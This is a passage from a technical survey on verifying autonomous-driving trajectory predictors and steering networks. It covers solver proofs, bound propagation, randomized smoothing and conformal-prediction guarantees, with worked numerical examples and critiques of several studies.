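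Soft constraints cause a milder version of the same problem, since they lower the probability of the unlawful path without removing it. A designer could limit the damage by never letting a rule reduce a path's probability by more than, say, half. The jaywalking pedestrian would then keep at least a 30% probability of crossing. This would somewhat reduce accuracy in the many scenes where people comply, and a benchmark based on displacement error would measure only that loss.

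Hard constraints are much safer when they encode physical limits than when they encode traffic rules. A driver can ignore a red light but cannot brake harder than the tyres allow, so removing physically impossible paths does not remove any dangerous path the driver could take, as long as the limits are generous enough. The logic layer's vehicle model is a constraint of this kind.

Violation forecasts like those by Gressenbuch and Althoff could also provide the early warning needed to drop a legal limit from the assumptions behind reachable sets. The warning would have to leave the ego vehicle enough time to brake. In the motorway tests, the networks were worst at forecasting the rarest violation.

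## Verification of the prediction network itself

Verifying a prediction network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has recorded, whereas a benchmark score describes how the network did on the scenes in its test set. For example, the region might contain every version of an observed path in which each position is off by at most 3 cm, and the property might be that the forecast end point moves by less than 1 m. The proof does not apply to inputs outside the region.

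### Decision trees that a solver can check

Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, verified a model much simpler than a neural network. GRIT estimates which exit of a junction a driver is heading for, which a predictor can then use to forecast the path. It has a small decision tree for each exit, learned from drone recordings. Each tree runs at most seven checks, and the result of each check multiplies a starting score of 0.5 by a learned weight. At one T-junction, being in the correct lane to go straight on multiplies the score by 1.97, and being angled to the left multiplies it by 0.30, which leaves about 0.29. GRIT then combines the scores with how common each exit was in the recordings.

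Brewitt and colleagues proved properties of the trees using Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints. They translated the trees into logic and gave them to Z3 with the negation of the property. If no values satisfy both, the property holds for every input. A check took 65 milliseconds per tree on average.

Z3 proved that a vehicle in the left-turn lane at the T-junction always has the left turn as its most probable goal. The equivalent property for the straight-on lane failed. Z3 returned a counterexample in which the vehicle is angled slightly to the left, with zero speed and a deceleration of 1 m/s². GRIT gives this vehicle a 20% chance of going straight on. The trees' scores alone would give 5%, but the probability is higher because most vehicles in the recordings went straight on. Brewitt and colleagues consider the prediction reasonable because such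 a vehicle may be about to turn. They then proved a weaker property, that the probability of going straight on is always above 20% in this lane.

The counterexample is also physically odd, since a stationary vehicle cannot slow down further. Z3 treats speed and acceleration as independent unless the formula relates them.

A proof also applies only to the formula, which may be narrower than the requirement it represents. For example, if a stopped vehicle would have to cross an oncoming vehicle's lane to reach its goal, the oncoming vehicle should not lower the score for that goal, because waiting for a gap explains the stop. This property held for 44 of 47 trees. But the formula compares an oncoming vehicle at exactly 20 m with one at 100 m, which represents an empty road, so the proof does not cover an oncoming vehicle at 15 m or 30 m.

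Each GRIT tree covers one exit at one of four mapped locations, so a new junction would need new trees and new proofs. A recurrent neural network was more accurate overall, although GRIT came close at two of the locations. The left-turn property would also hold for a driver who sits in the left-turn lane and then goes straight.

### Solvers and bound propagation for neural networks

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose x is the error in one measured position, between −0.1 and 0.1 m, and a tiny network shifts its forecast by

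shift = 10 · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

The shift must stay below 1.5 m. A solver can prove this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is positive, the second neuron is zero and the shift is 10x, which is at most 1 m. If x is negative, the first neuron is zero and the shift is again at most 1 m. If n neurons can switch within the region, there may be 2ⁿ cases, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion.

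Bound propagation avoids the cases by passing ranges through the network. In the simplest version, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so the shift lies between 0 and 2 m. This range is too loose to prove the requirement because the method doesn't account for the two neurons being unable to reach their maximum together. CROWN, a widely used method, tracks how each neuron's output depends on the input by enclosing that output between straight lines. Here ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.05, and ReLU(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.05. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so the shift is at most 1 m.

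In larger networks, the straight lines leave gaps that add up across layers. The final range is never narrower than the true one but may be wider, so a failed proof does not mean that the network violates the requirement.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested an exact and an approximate method on 20 problems from a benchmark of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The exact method proved 8 properties, found 3 violations and reached the 15-minute time limit on the other 9 problems. The approximate method proved 10 properties, found 3 violations and left 7 problems undecided, taking less than a second per problem on average.

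### Proofs for steering networks

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied CROWN to networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. For each of two roads in the CARLA simulator, they trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The largest network had about 102,000 ReLU neurons.

At points along each road, they rendered a clear image and a foggy one from the same camera position and blended them:

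image(s) = clear + s · (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The region then has one unknown at each point, the strength s, instead of thousands of independent pixels, which keeps the bounds fairly tight. Ghalan and colleagues also divided the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded each separately. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

That limit comes from the lane's width. The car has 0.67 m to spare on either side, and at 32 km/h a steering error of about 0.84° uses this up in 1.85 seconds. The proof requires the average deviation along the route to stay below 0.84°, however strong the fog is at each point. The proof takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

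On the highway, the verdicts matched the driving tests in every case, although Ghalan and colleagues had fitted the 1.85 seconds to laps on that road. On the urban arterial, the network trained in all conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but the proof failed for both. The proof had to cover fog that changes from one point to the next, while the fog in a test lap is the same everywhere. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of changing fog that exceed the limit, so the verdict was correct for the larger region.

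With the network trained only in clear weather, the car left the lane on every lap in full fog on the arterial road, even though the network's average deviation there was 69% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to a deviation of 101% of the limit at an intermediate fog strength of 0.41, but the car drove those laps in full fog, so the intermediate strength can't be the reason. Perhaps the car drifted away from the recorded camera positions and its camera then produced images that the proof did not cover.

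Averaging over a whole route can also hide errors, because steering too far left on one stretch cancels steering too far right on another. The proof measures deviation from the network's own steering in clear weather, which may be imperfect. With low sun on the arterial road, one network passed the proof even though it had reached the edge of its lane in the driving test.

### Why large predictors are out of reach

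These steering networks produce one number and do not forecast other road users, so the results do not extend to multi-agent prediction. Verifying a multi-agent predictor would also mean covering a far larger input region. In Argoverse 2, a scene with 20 tracked road users has 2,000 position coordinates in its five seconds of history, and each could be slightly wrong.

Many recent predictors also use attention, which weighs each road user's track against the others and against the map. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. If each factor can lie between 0.9 and 1.1, a verification method that bounds them separately has to allow a product between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide. A large predictor repeats these multiplications in many layers.

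Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 does not yet handle attention. It does handle some graph networks, which pass information between connected nodes as some predictors do between road users, but the test case was a model of a small power grid. For networks too large for a proof, NNV3 uses sampling to give a calibration-based guarantee instead.

### How small changes distort forecasts

Most research on verifying predictors concerns perturbation robustness, largely because published attacks have shown how unstable forecasts can be. An attack searches for a small change to an observed path that distorts the forecast as much as possible. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a pedestrian's forecast moves by more than 2 m. Ordinary perception errors can have a similar effect. In the same example, replacing the accurate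 track with one from an off-the-shelf detection and tracking system changed the forecast considerably.

A predictor has to infer speed from positions that are close together in time, which is part of why small errors in its input can cause large errors in its forecast. In Argoverse 2 the positions are 0.1 seconds apart, so a 10 cm error in the latest one changes the apparent speed by 1 m/s, which adds up to 6 m over a six-second forecast. Predictors use more than two positions, so the effect is usually smaller. Training a predictor to resist known attacks helps, but Bahari and colleagues point out that stronger attacks tend to overcome such defences. A guarantee would have to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

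### TrajPAC

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TRAJPAC*, considered every version of a recorded scene in which each observed coordinate moves by up to 3 cm. They defined two properties. A predictor has "pure robustness" if its forecasts stay within 0.5 m of the original forecast, averaged over the path. It has "label robustness" if they stay within 1 m of the path that the pedestrian actually took. Their tool, TrajPAC, checks either property in three steps:

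1. It makes thousands of random changes within the 3 cm limit and runs the predictor on each one.
2. It fits a linear formula that estimates the forecast's deviation from these changes, with the smallest margin of error that covers all the samples.
3. It calculates the largest deviation that the formula gives anywhere in the region and adds the margin. If the result is below the limit, the predictor passes.

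The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With 99% confidence, at most 1% of random changes produce a deviation outside the margin. The basic method needs at least

(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

samples, where ε is the permitted 1%, η is the remaining 1% of doubt, T is the number of observed positions per road user and N is the number of neighbours. With 8 positions and 5 neighbours this is about 20,300 samples. For the scene with 20 road users and 50 positions each, it would be about 401,000. TrajPAC reduces the number by concentrating on the coordinates that matter most.

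Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors on 15 paths from ETH/UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian recordings. The predictors violated label robustness in 27 of the 60 cases and pure robustness in 5. They were therefore stable more often than accurate, although the two properties use different limits. AgentFormer violated label robustness on 13 paths and MemoNet on 2, even though their average errors on the unchanged paths were almost the same (0.39 and 0.40 m).

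Fitting the formula takes about a second, but at the published rates, collecting the samples for a path takes roughly 13 minutes with Trajectron++, the fastest of the four predictors, and 14 hours with MID, the slowest.

The remaining 1% is a weakness against deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose changes at random. Zhang and colleagues attacked two of the predictors and found no counterexample in any case that TrajPAC had passed. This is encouraging, but a better attack might still find one.

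### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a predictor provably stable. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the observed positions, runs the predictor many times and combines the forecasts. Two slightly different observed paths produce largely the same noisy versions, so the combined forecasts cannot differ much. The method works with any predictor, including one that uses attention.

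Bahari and colleagues take the median of the noisy forecasts for each coordinate. If the observed path changes by at most R in total, the median stays between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the original noisy forecasts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.1 m, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Raising σ to 0.4 m changes them to the 40th and 60th, which usually narrows the range, but the extra noise makes the forecast less accurate.

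The tests used pedestrian recordings, mostly from ETH and UCY, with R = 0.1 m and 4.8-second forecasts. The table gives the average final error.

| Predictor | Original | Smoothed | Smoothed, worst case within R |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

At the lowest noise level, smoothing raised the error by only 1 to 6%. Smoothed EqMotion took less than 0.1 seconds per forecast on one graphics processor, which may be fast enough for a vehicle. But it estimated the percentiles from only 100 noisy samples, and the theorem applies to the exact percentiles.

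The certified regions are also large. Another pedestrian was inside the region in 49 to 57% of the examples, whereas the ordinary forecasts collided with another pedestrian in about 10%. A planner that stayed out of every region would have little room to move near a crowd.

#### The certified radius in TrajRS

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, calculate how large a change a smoothed predictor can withstand. The designer first sets a limit on the forecast's distance from the true path, which was an average of 2 m in the main ETH/UCY test. If at least a fraction p of the noisy forecasts meet this limit, and p is more than one half, the certified radius is

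R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.1 m and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is about 0.13 m. The theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy forecasts still meet the limit after any change within this radius. More generally, after a change of size r, the fraction is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ):

| Change in the observed path | Noisy forecasts guaranteed to meet the limit |
|---|---|
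| None | 90% |
| 5 cm | 78% |
| 10 cm | 61% |
| 12.8 cm | 50% |

The radius limits the combined change in all observed positions of all road users, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 8 observed positions of one pedestrian shift by the same distance, each can move by at most 4.5 cm. For six pedestrians at once, the limit is less than 2 cm per position. Random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each of one pedestrian's 16 coordinates typically produce a combined change of about 20 cm, which is outside the radius.

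More noise increases the radius but can reduce accuracy. The next table gives the average displacement error on ETH/UCY for the best of 20 forecasts.

| Predictor | Original | σ = 0.1 m | σ = 0.4 m | σ = 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 m | 0.28 m | 0.27 m | 0.26 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 m | 0.14 m | 0.26 m | 0.41 m |
| MID | 0.27 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| MemoNet | 0.21 m | 0.23 m | 0.39 m | 0.59 m |

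Zhang and colleagues think the improvements come from how TrajRS groups similar forecasts, which removes some outliers. MemoNet's error nearly triples at the highest noise level, although it was the most robust predictor in the TrajPAC tests.

Each certificate used 10,000 noisy inputs. Even if all of them pass, the certified p is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.32 m for σ = 0.1 m. Zhang and colleagues describe the running time only as competitive with methods like TrajPAC. At the rate measured for MID in the TrajPAC study, 10,000 samples would take about 20 hours.

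TrajRS also needs the true future path to calculate p, so it can only certify recorded scenes. A vehicle on the road could calculate the percentile bounds of Bahari and colleagues for a single forecast, because they do not depend on that path.

### From stable to safe

TrajRS can certify a forecast that is dangerously wrong. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a pedestrian at the kerb will stand still, but they walk into the road at 0.75 m/s. After 4.8 seconds they are 3.6 m from the forecast position, about the width of a traffic lane. The average error over the path is still 1.95 m, within the 2 m limit. If the forecast stays the same for all noisy versions of the observed path, TrajRS gives it the largest certified radius available.

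The main certificates also cover only the best of 20 forecasts, as minADE does. TrajRS has a stricter version that requires nearly all forecasts to be close to the true path. For one pedestrian in the ETH/UCY recordings, it could not certify two of the four predictors at an error limit of 2 m. With the limit raised to 5 m, their certified radii were 0.56 and 0.70 m. But this version penalises a predictor for returning different futures. For the car waiting in the side road, the "waits" mode has an average error of 4.67 m if the car pulls out, so a predictor that returns both modes would fail at 2 m, while one that always forecasts the same future could pass whenever that forecast is right.

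Smoothing can remove a useful warning. Suppose the waiting car begins to creep forward, and its last four measured positions are 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm ahead of where it stood, a combined change of 27 cm in Euclidean norm. Suppose also that 5% of the noisy forecasts had the car pulling out while it was stationary. With σ = 0.4 m, the highest noise level that Bahari and colleagues used, at most 17% of the noisy forecasts can have it pulling out after it has crept forward. The median forecast therefore still keeps the car in the side road, however well the original network recognises creeping. With σ = 0.1 m the limit is 86%, which allows the median forecast to show the car pulling out but gives weaker protection against noise.

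Specifications would probably be more useful if they described how a forecast should respond to meaningful changes, as GRIT's properties do. For example, a developer could require the probability of pulling out to rise as the car creeps forward. The distance crept is a single unknown, like the fog in the steering study, so the input region would be small. Passing bounds through attention would still be difficult.

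These tests of perturbation robustness also used recordings of pedestrians. Vehicles move several times faster, and their predictors often use more closely spaced positions, so the radii and the loss of accuracy may be different. Perception can also fail in ways that none of these regions include, such as by missing a pedestrian or swapping the tracks of two cars. Even for ordinary position errors, a certificate with a radius of 13 cm is useful only if the total error rarely exceeds 13 cm on the road, and finding out how often it does requires measuring the perception system's errors.

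## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Developers can run a predictor on recorded scenes outside its training data and measure how often its error exceeds a given distance. Conformal prediction uses these errors to draw a region around each new forecast that contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs only the predictor's outputs, so it is as easy to apply to a large network with attention as to a small decision tree. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends the method for autonomous systems because it is simple and fast and makes no assumptions about the learned model or the shape of the error distribution.

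### A radius from 99 errors

The usual version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration scenes separate from the training scenes, on which the errors would look too small. For a position three seconds ahead, it works as follows:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the recordings and set K other scenes aside.
2. Run the predictor on each of these K scenes and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position.
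3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a permitted failure probability δ and take the error with rank p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

With 99 errors and δ = 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. A new scene adds a 100th error. If the scene is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. Lindemann and colleagues explain in their survey that the coverage is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1) if the errors vary continuously. That bound is 96% here, so the method doesn't make the circle much larger than necessary.

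A poor predictor gets the same 95% guarantee as a good one, but with a larger circle. The radius would also be the same whether the four errors above the 95th were 5 m or 50 m.

Suppose all 99 calibration scenes show a car waiting in a side road, and the predictor always forecasts that it will keep waiting. In four scenes the car pulls out and is 9 m from its forecast position after three seconds, while in the other 95 it stays within 0.5 m of the forecast. The radius of the 95% prediction region is the 95th smallest error, which is at most 0.5 m. The region therefore excludes the main road, and the 95% guarantee still holds even though about 4% of these cars pull out into that road. If a fifth car had pulled out in the same way, the radius would have been 9 m, and the region would have reached into the main road at every side road.

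A predictor with several modes can avoid this jump. If the developer measures the distance to the nearest mode, and the "pulls out" mode is always within 1.5 m of the cars that pull out, the radius with five such cars is 1.5 m. The region is then a small circle around each mode. But the region is the same whether the predictor gave "pulls out" a probability of 20% or 1%, so the planner still has to decide which circles to avoid.

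### Covering the whole path

A planner needs to know where the other car will be at many future times. If each time has its own 95% circle, the car may leave at least one of the circles on far more than 5% of paths. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the times. With 99 calibration errors at each time, the ranks are:

| Future times | Permitted failures at each | Rank of the error to use |
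|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 98 |
| 5 | 1% | 99 (the largest) |
| 6 | 0.83% | 100 (no such error) |

Covering six prediction times would require a hundredth calibration error, but the data contain only 99, so no finite radius gives the guarantee. Six times require at least 119 calibration scenes, and the 60 time steps of an Argoverse 2 forecast require at least 1,199. At these minimum sizes, the radius at each step is the largest error in the whole calibration set.

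Dividing the 5% makes the bounds wider than necessary because it allows for the case in which the failures at different times all happen on different paths. In practice, they tend to happen on the same paths. A car that turns off unexpectedly after three seconds will also be far from its forecast after four, five and six. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) finds that such bounds become too wide for planning as the number of time steps grows, and describes how more recent methods treat the whole path as one item.

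Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, do this by giving each path a single score, the largest of its scaled errors:

score = max over t of (error at time t) / αₜ

The constant αₜ is the largest error at time t in a separate set of paths, such as the training data. Suppose it is 1 m, 2 m and 4 m after one, two and three seconds. A path with errors of 0.5, 0.8 and 3 m has scaled errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.75, so its score is 0.75, the largest of the three. If the 95th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.8, the radii are 0.8 m, 1.6 m and 3.2 m, and 95% of new paths stay inside all three circles. Because each path has one score, 99 paths are enough for any number of time steps. The constants determine how the permitted error is spread over time. According to Geng and colleagues, Cleaveland and others choose them by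 optimisation, which makes the regions tighter.

### Calibrating a requirement

An engineer may care less about the exact path than about whether it satisfies a formula, such as one requiring the gap to always stay above 5 m. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) presents two monitors that run while a system operates. Both use a learned predictor to complete the path observed so far, then estimate whether the completed path will satisfy an STL formula.

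The direct method calibrates the formula's robustness value. For each calibration path, it calculates

R = robustness value of the forecast − robustness value of the true path

A positive R means that the forecast was too optimistic. The method sorts these differences and takes the one with rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the margin C. The exact guarantee is

P(forecast value − true value ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

In the earlier example, the forecast gaps were 9, 7, 6 and 5.5 m, so the forecast's robustness is 0.5 m. If C is 0.4 m, the true robustness is at least 0.1 m with 95% probability, and the monitor clears the path. If C is 0.8 m, the lower bound is −0.3 m, and the monitor raises a warning.

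Unlike displacement error, R depends on the direction of the mistake. If the car ahead ends up farther away than forecast, R is negative and doesn't increase the margin.

The indirect method first calibrates the predicted positions, as in the circles above, and then calculates the lowest robustness value that any path inside the circles could have. Suppose the radii at the four measurements are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 m. An error in the other car's position can change the gap by at most the size of the error, so the forecast margins of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 m shrink to 3.8, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.7 m. The lower bound is −0.7 m, so the monitor warns, while the direct method with C = 0.4 m would not. The indirect method is more cautious here, but it also identifies the last measurement as the problem, which could help the planner correct its path. The same circles can be used for any number of formulas, whereas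 the direct method needs a new margin for each formula, with a separate 5% failure allowance for each.

Lindemann and colleagues divided δ among the time steps in their indirect method, which widened the prediction regions in their test on a simulated F-16 aircraft. The formula covered 200 time steps, and there were 5,680 calibration flights. The rank was 5,680, so the region at each step was as wide as the largest error in any of the flights.

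#### What the monitor's 95% means

The 95% guarantee covers all situations, including those in which the monitor warned, so it does not ensure that a path the monitor has cleared will satisfy the formula with 95% probability. In 1,000 situations, about 50 forecasts may be too optimistic by more than C. If traffic is dense and the monitor clears only 200 situations, all 50 could be among them, and a quarter of the cleared paths could violate the requirement. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional, but a driver or planner acting on the monitor's "clear" would want the probability given that the monitor has cleared the path.

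The guarantee also does not show that the monitor detects any violations. If only 2% of paths violate a requirement, a monitor that never warns is right 98% of the time.

### The lane-keeping experiment

Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method on a simulated car driving through a long 180-degree left turn in CARLA. They used two neural-network controllers. One imitated recorded driving, and the other used a control barrier function learned from expert demonstrations, a mathematical condition intended to keep the car within a safe region. Random noise disturbed the controls, and the car's starting position varied.

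Each controller had 1,000 recorded runs: 700 for training the predictor, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. With δ = 5%, the margin C was the 191st smallest of the 200 differences. The first requirement was for the car to stay within 2.25 m of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. The second was for the car to return within five seconds whenever it strayed by 1.25 m or more, and then to stay within 1.25 m for another five seconds.

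| Requirement | Controller | Runs within the margin C | Violations the monitor cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m | Imitation | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Stay within 2.25 m | Barrier function | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Return to the centre | Imitation | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Return to the centre | Barrier function | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The result of 92 is not evidence against the method. With 100 test runs and a true coverage of 95%, chance alone often produces a difference of two or three runs, and the choice of calibration runs adds more variation. For the same reason, the two results of 95 confirm the 95% figure only roughly.

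The predictor forecast only the ego vehicle's own position in its lane, not the behaviour of other drivers, who can change their minds or respond to the ego vehicle. The test also checked only one moment in each run, at about the same place in the turn. A monitor on the road would repeat the check many times a minute, with a 5% chance of failure each time.

Lindemann and colleagues did not run the indirect method on the car because they had too little calibration data. With the 5% divided among the time steps, 200 runs can cover at most ten.

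### What the 95% averages over

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration scenes and the new scene would not change their joint distribution. Independent scenes drawn from the same source meet this requirement, but the scenes in many driving datasets do not. If a developer cuts 99 overlapping scenes from ten drives, scenes from the same drive share a driver, a road and the weather, so the calibration set contains much less information than 99 independent scenes. If the developer calibrates in one city and the vehicle drives in another, there is no reason to expect the error on a new scene to be equally likely to take any rank.

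Even with exchangeable scenes, the guarantee is an average over different kinds of scene. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scenes are on motorways, where the regions contain the true path 99% of the time, and 100 are at junctions, where they contain it only 59% of the time. Overall coverage is 95%, but it would be much lower for a vehicle that mostly drives in towns.

Calibrating junctions separately solves this problem, as long as there are at least 19 scenes in each category. But the same problem occurs within a category, since some junctions have hidden side roads and others don't. *Robust Conformal Prediction* describes a more flexible method in which a second network estimates how large the error is likely to be in a given scene. The method divides each calibration error by the estimate for its scene, then on the road multiplies the radius by the estimate for the current scene. This gives wide regions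 in difficult scenes and narrow ones in easy scenes. The 95% is still an average over all scenes, although a good second network would spread the failures more evenly among them.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. By chance, a set may contain too few difficult scenes and give a radius that is too small, which affects every vehicle that uses the set. With 99 independent scenes, true coverage is below 91% for about one set in twenty and above 98% for about one in twenty. With 9,999 scenes, it is between about 94.6% and 95.4% for nine sets in ten, so this uncertainty is easy to reduce if data are plentiful.

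#### When other drivers react

Using the regions can invalidate the calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates with recordings in which the ego vehicle passes side roads at 50 km/h and 4% of waiting cars pull out. The planner then uses the regions and slows to 30 km/h near side roads. Some waiting drivers take this as an invitation, and now 10% pull out. If the old regions contain only the paths of cars that wait, their coverage falls to 90% or less.

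The developer can record new data with the slower vehicle and recalibrate. The new regions will be larger, the planner may slow down further, and other drivers may respond to that too. This process could settle after a few rounds, but split conformal prediction does not guarantee that it will. Tests on replayed recordings would not reveal the problem.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

The 2023 paper by Zhao and colleagues extends the guarantee to roads that differ from the calibration data by a limited amount. One measure of this difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If 4% of cars pull out in the calibration data, a total variation of 0.03 allows for up to 7% on the road.

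For a total variation of at most ε, the paper's formulas reduce to a small change in the rank:

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 99 calibration errors and δ = 5%, a shift of 0.02 changes the rank from 95 to 97, and a shift of 0.04 changes it to 99, the largest error. If the shift ε is 0.05 or more, no finite region gives the guarantee, however many calibration scenes there are. The permitted shift must be smaller than the permitted failure probability, because otherwise every case that the shift adds on the road could be a failure.

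This condition is demanding. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to groups of interacting agents in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They calibrated on simulated drones with a target speed of 6 and tested on drones with a target speed of 5.9. The estimated shift for one drone's forecasts was 0.172. The method still worked because they had asked for only 80% coverage, but this change in speed of less than 2% would have made a 95% guarantee impossible. Roadworks or rain could easily change traffic by more than that.

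How much the regions grow depends on the largest errors. The last column of the next table gives the factors by which the change in rank would widen the direct method's margin if the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero. All three tests aimed for 80% coverage.

| Simulated system | Change after calibration | Estimated shift ε | Margin compared with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Starting positions moved by 1 cm in two directions | 0.051 | 1.2 times |
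| Aircraft | Random noise in altitude rose from 3 to 3.5 ft | 0.142 | 1.9 times |
| Drone in a group of five | Target speed fell from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 2.3 times |

Prediction errors in driving probably have longer tails than a bell curve, because most cars do roughly what the predictor expects and a few do something very different. The regions would then grow by more than these factors. In the side-road example with four cars pulling out, raising the rank from 95 to 96 would increase the radius from 0.5 m to 9 m.

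#### Choosing the bound

The guarantee is valid only if ε is at least as large as the true shift. To estimate the shift for the robot arm, the researchers calculated scores for 800 paths from before the change and 800 from after it, fitted a smooth curve to each set of scores, and measured the area between the curves. They used the largest estimate across their methods as ε.

This was a reasonable way to check the theory, but it would make little sense in a vehicle, because a developer with 800 suitable scenes from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly and would not need ε. The bound is useful when such scenes are scarce, but the estimate of ε is then poor. Both papers acknowledge that ε will often be unknown and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter, as engineers do in robust control. The resulting 95% guarantee then depends on a judgement about ε that the data cannot confirm.

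With the estimated bounds, the direct method reached its 80% target in the main tests, while the version that ignored the shift fell short. The 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues also compared three types of predictor with a 70% target. Coverage in 100 test runs was 69%, 78% and 87%. The least accurate predictor had the highest coverage because its errors produced the widest margin. The indirect methods covered every run with all three predictors, so their regions were larger than necessary.

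The more informative methods can also be slow. For a group of ten drones, the direct method took about 0.09 seconds to check one path, while the indirect method based on positions took 7.8 seconds. A vehicle that updates its forecasts ten times a second could use only the faster one. (A variant that calibrates each predicate in the formula took 0.19 seconds.)

### Tests on model cars

Reachable sets require bounds on sensor errors, and in recent driving experiments Geng and colleagues used calibration data to obtain these bounds for a car's own sensors. A neural network estimates the car's state from laser measurements, and conformal prediction bounds the network's error with a chosen probability. The reachable sets calculated from this bound contain the car's path with the same probability.

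The bounds vary with the car's state because camera images may blur at high speed, for example, and laser beams may reflect badly at certain angles to a wall. A single bound for the whole track would have to allow for the worst conditions everywhere. Geng and colleagues use a search algorithm to divide the possible states into regions with their own bounds, while keeping the probability guarantee for the whole path. In tests on a one-tenth-scale racing car, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that varied only with time.

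Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict whether a car steered from camera images will stay on the track for a given number of future frames. They want the predicted probabilities to be calibrated, so that when the system predicts an 80% chance of staying on the track, the car does so about 80% of the time. One version estimates the probability directly from recent images. Another, which was better at predicting far ahead, first forecasts what the camera will see and then judges whether that future is safe.

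Mao and colleagues used new, unlabelled images to adapt the part of the system that assesses safety when conditions changed. This kept its accuracy high and substantially reduced false positives. They tested it on physical model cars as well as in simulation, which goes further than the tests on aircraft, robot arms and drones. But this kind of adaptation favours confident answers, and without labels the system cannot check whether its confidence is justified in conditions that differ greatly from its training.

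Both studies concern a car's own position on a track. They support using calibration for perception errors but do not test forecasts of other drivers, where exchangeability is harder to defend.

### What 95% means on the road

Suppose a predictor with exactly 95% coverage makes a six-second forecast for one other car every six seconds. It would make 600 forecasts an hour and miss on 30 of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The predictor would miss 30 million times in those million hours, so to match human drivers, no more than about one miss in 30 million could lead to a fatal accident.

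Most misses are harmless, as when a car leaves its predicted region by braking gently far ahead or turning away from the ego vehicle. Even when a miss is dangerous, the ego vehicle gets new forecasts a fraction of a second later and may still have time to brake. But calibration does not limit the share of misses that are dangerous, and there is reason to expect dangerous ones to be over-represented, since unusual manoeuvres cause both large errors and crashes.

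Requiring a higher probability does not solve the problem. To allow only one miss per million hours, the developer would need a failure probability of one in 600 million for each forecast. The calibration set would need about 600 million scenes, or a million hours of driving, and the region would be as large as the worst error in all of them. The total variation distance between the calibration scenes and those on the road would also have to be below one in 600 million, a shift too small for any developer to measure.

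A 95% region is more useful when safety does not depend on it. An ego vehicle with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre can use the region to drive smoothly and rely on reachable sets for the worst case. It can also count misses to check whether the calibration is still valid, because it observes the true position a few seconds after each forecast. In 1,000 independent forecasts, it should count about 50 misses, give or take 14. If it counts 100, traffic has almost certainly changed since the calibration, and the developer can recalibrate or restrict where the vehicle drives.

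Developers can also calibrate on the dangerous cases alone. Lindemann and colleagues mention an earlier method by Luo and others that limits how often a monitor misses a failure. For example, a developer could collect 99 recordings of drivers running a red light, calculate the predictor's warning level for each, and set the alarm threshold at the fifth lowest level. The warning level for a new red-light runner from the same population would then exceed the threshold with 95% probability, however rare such drivers are.

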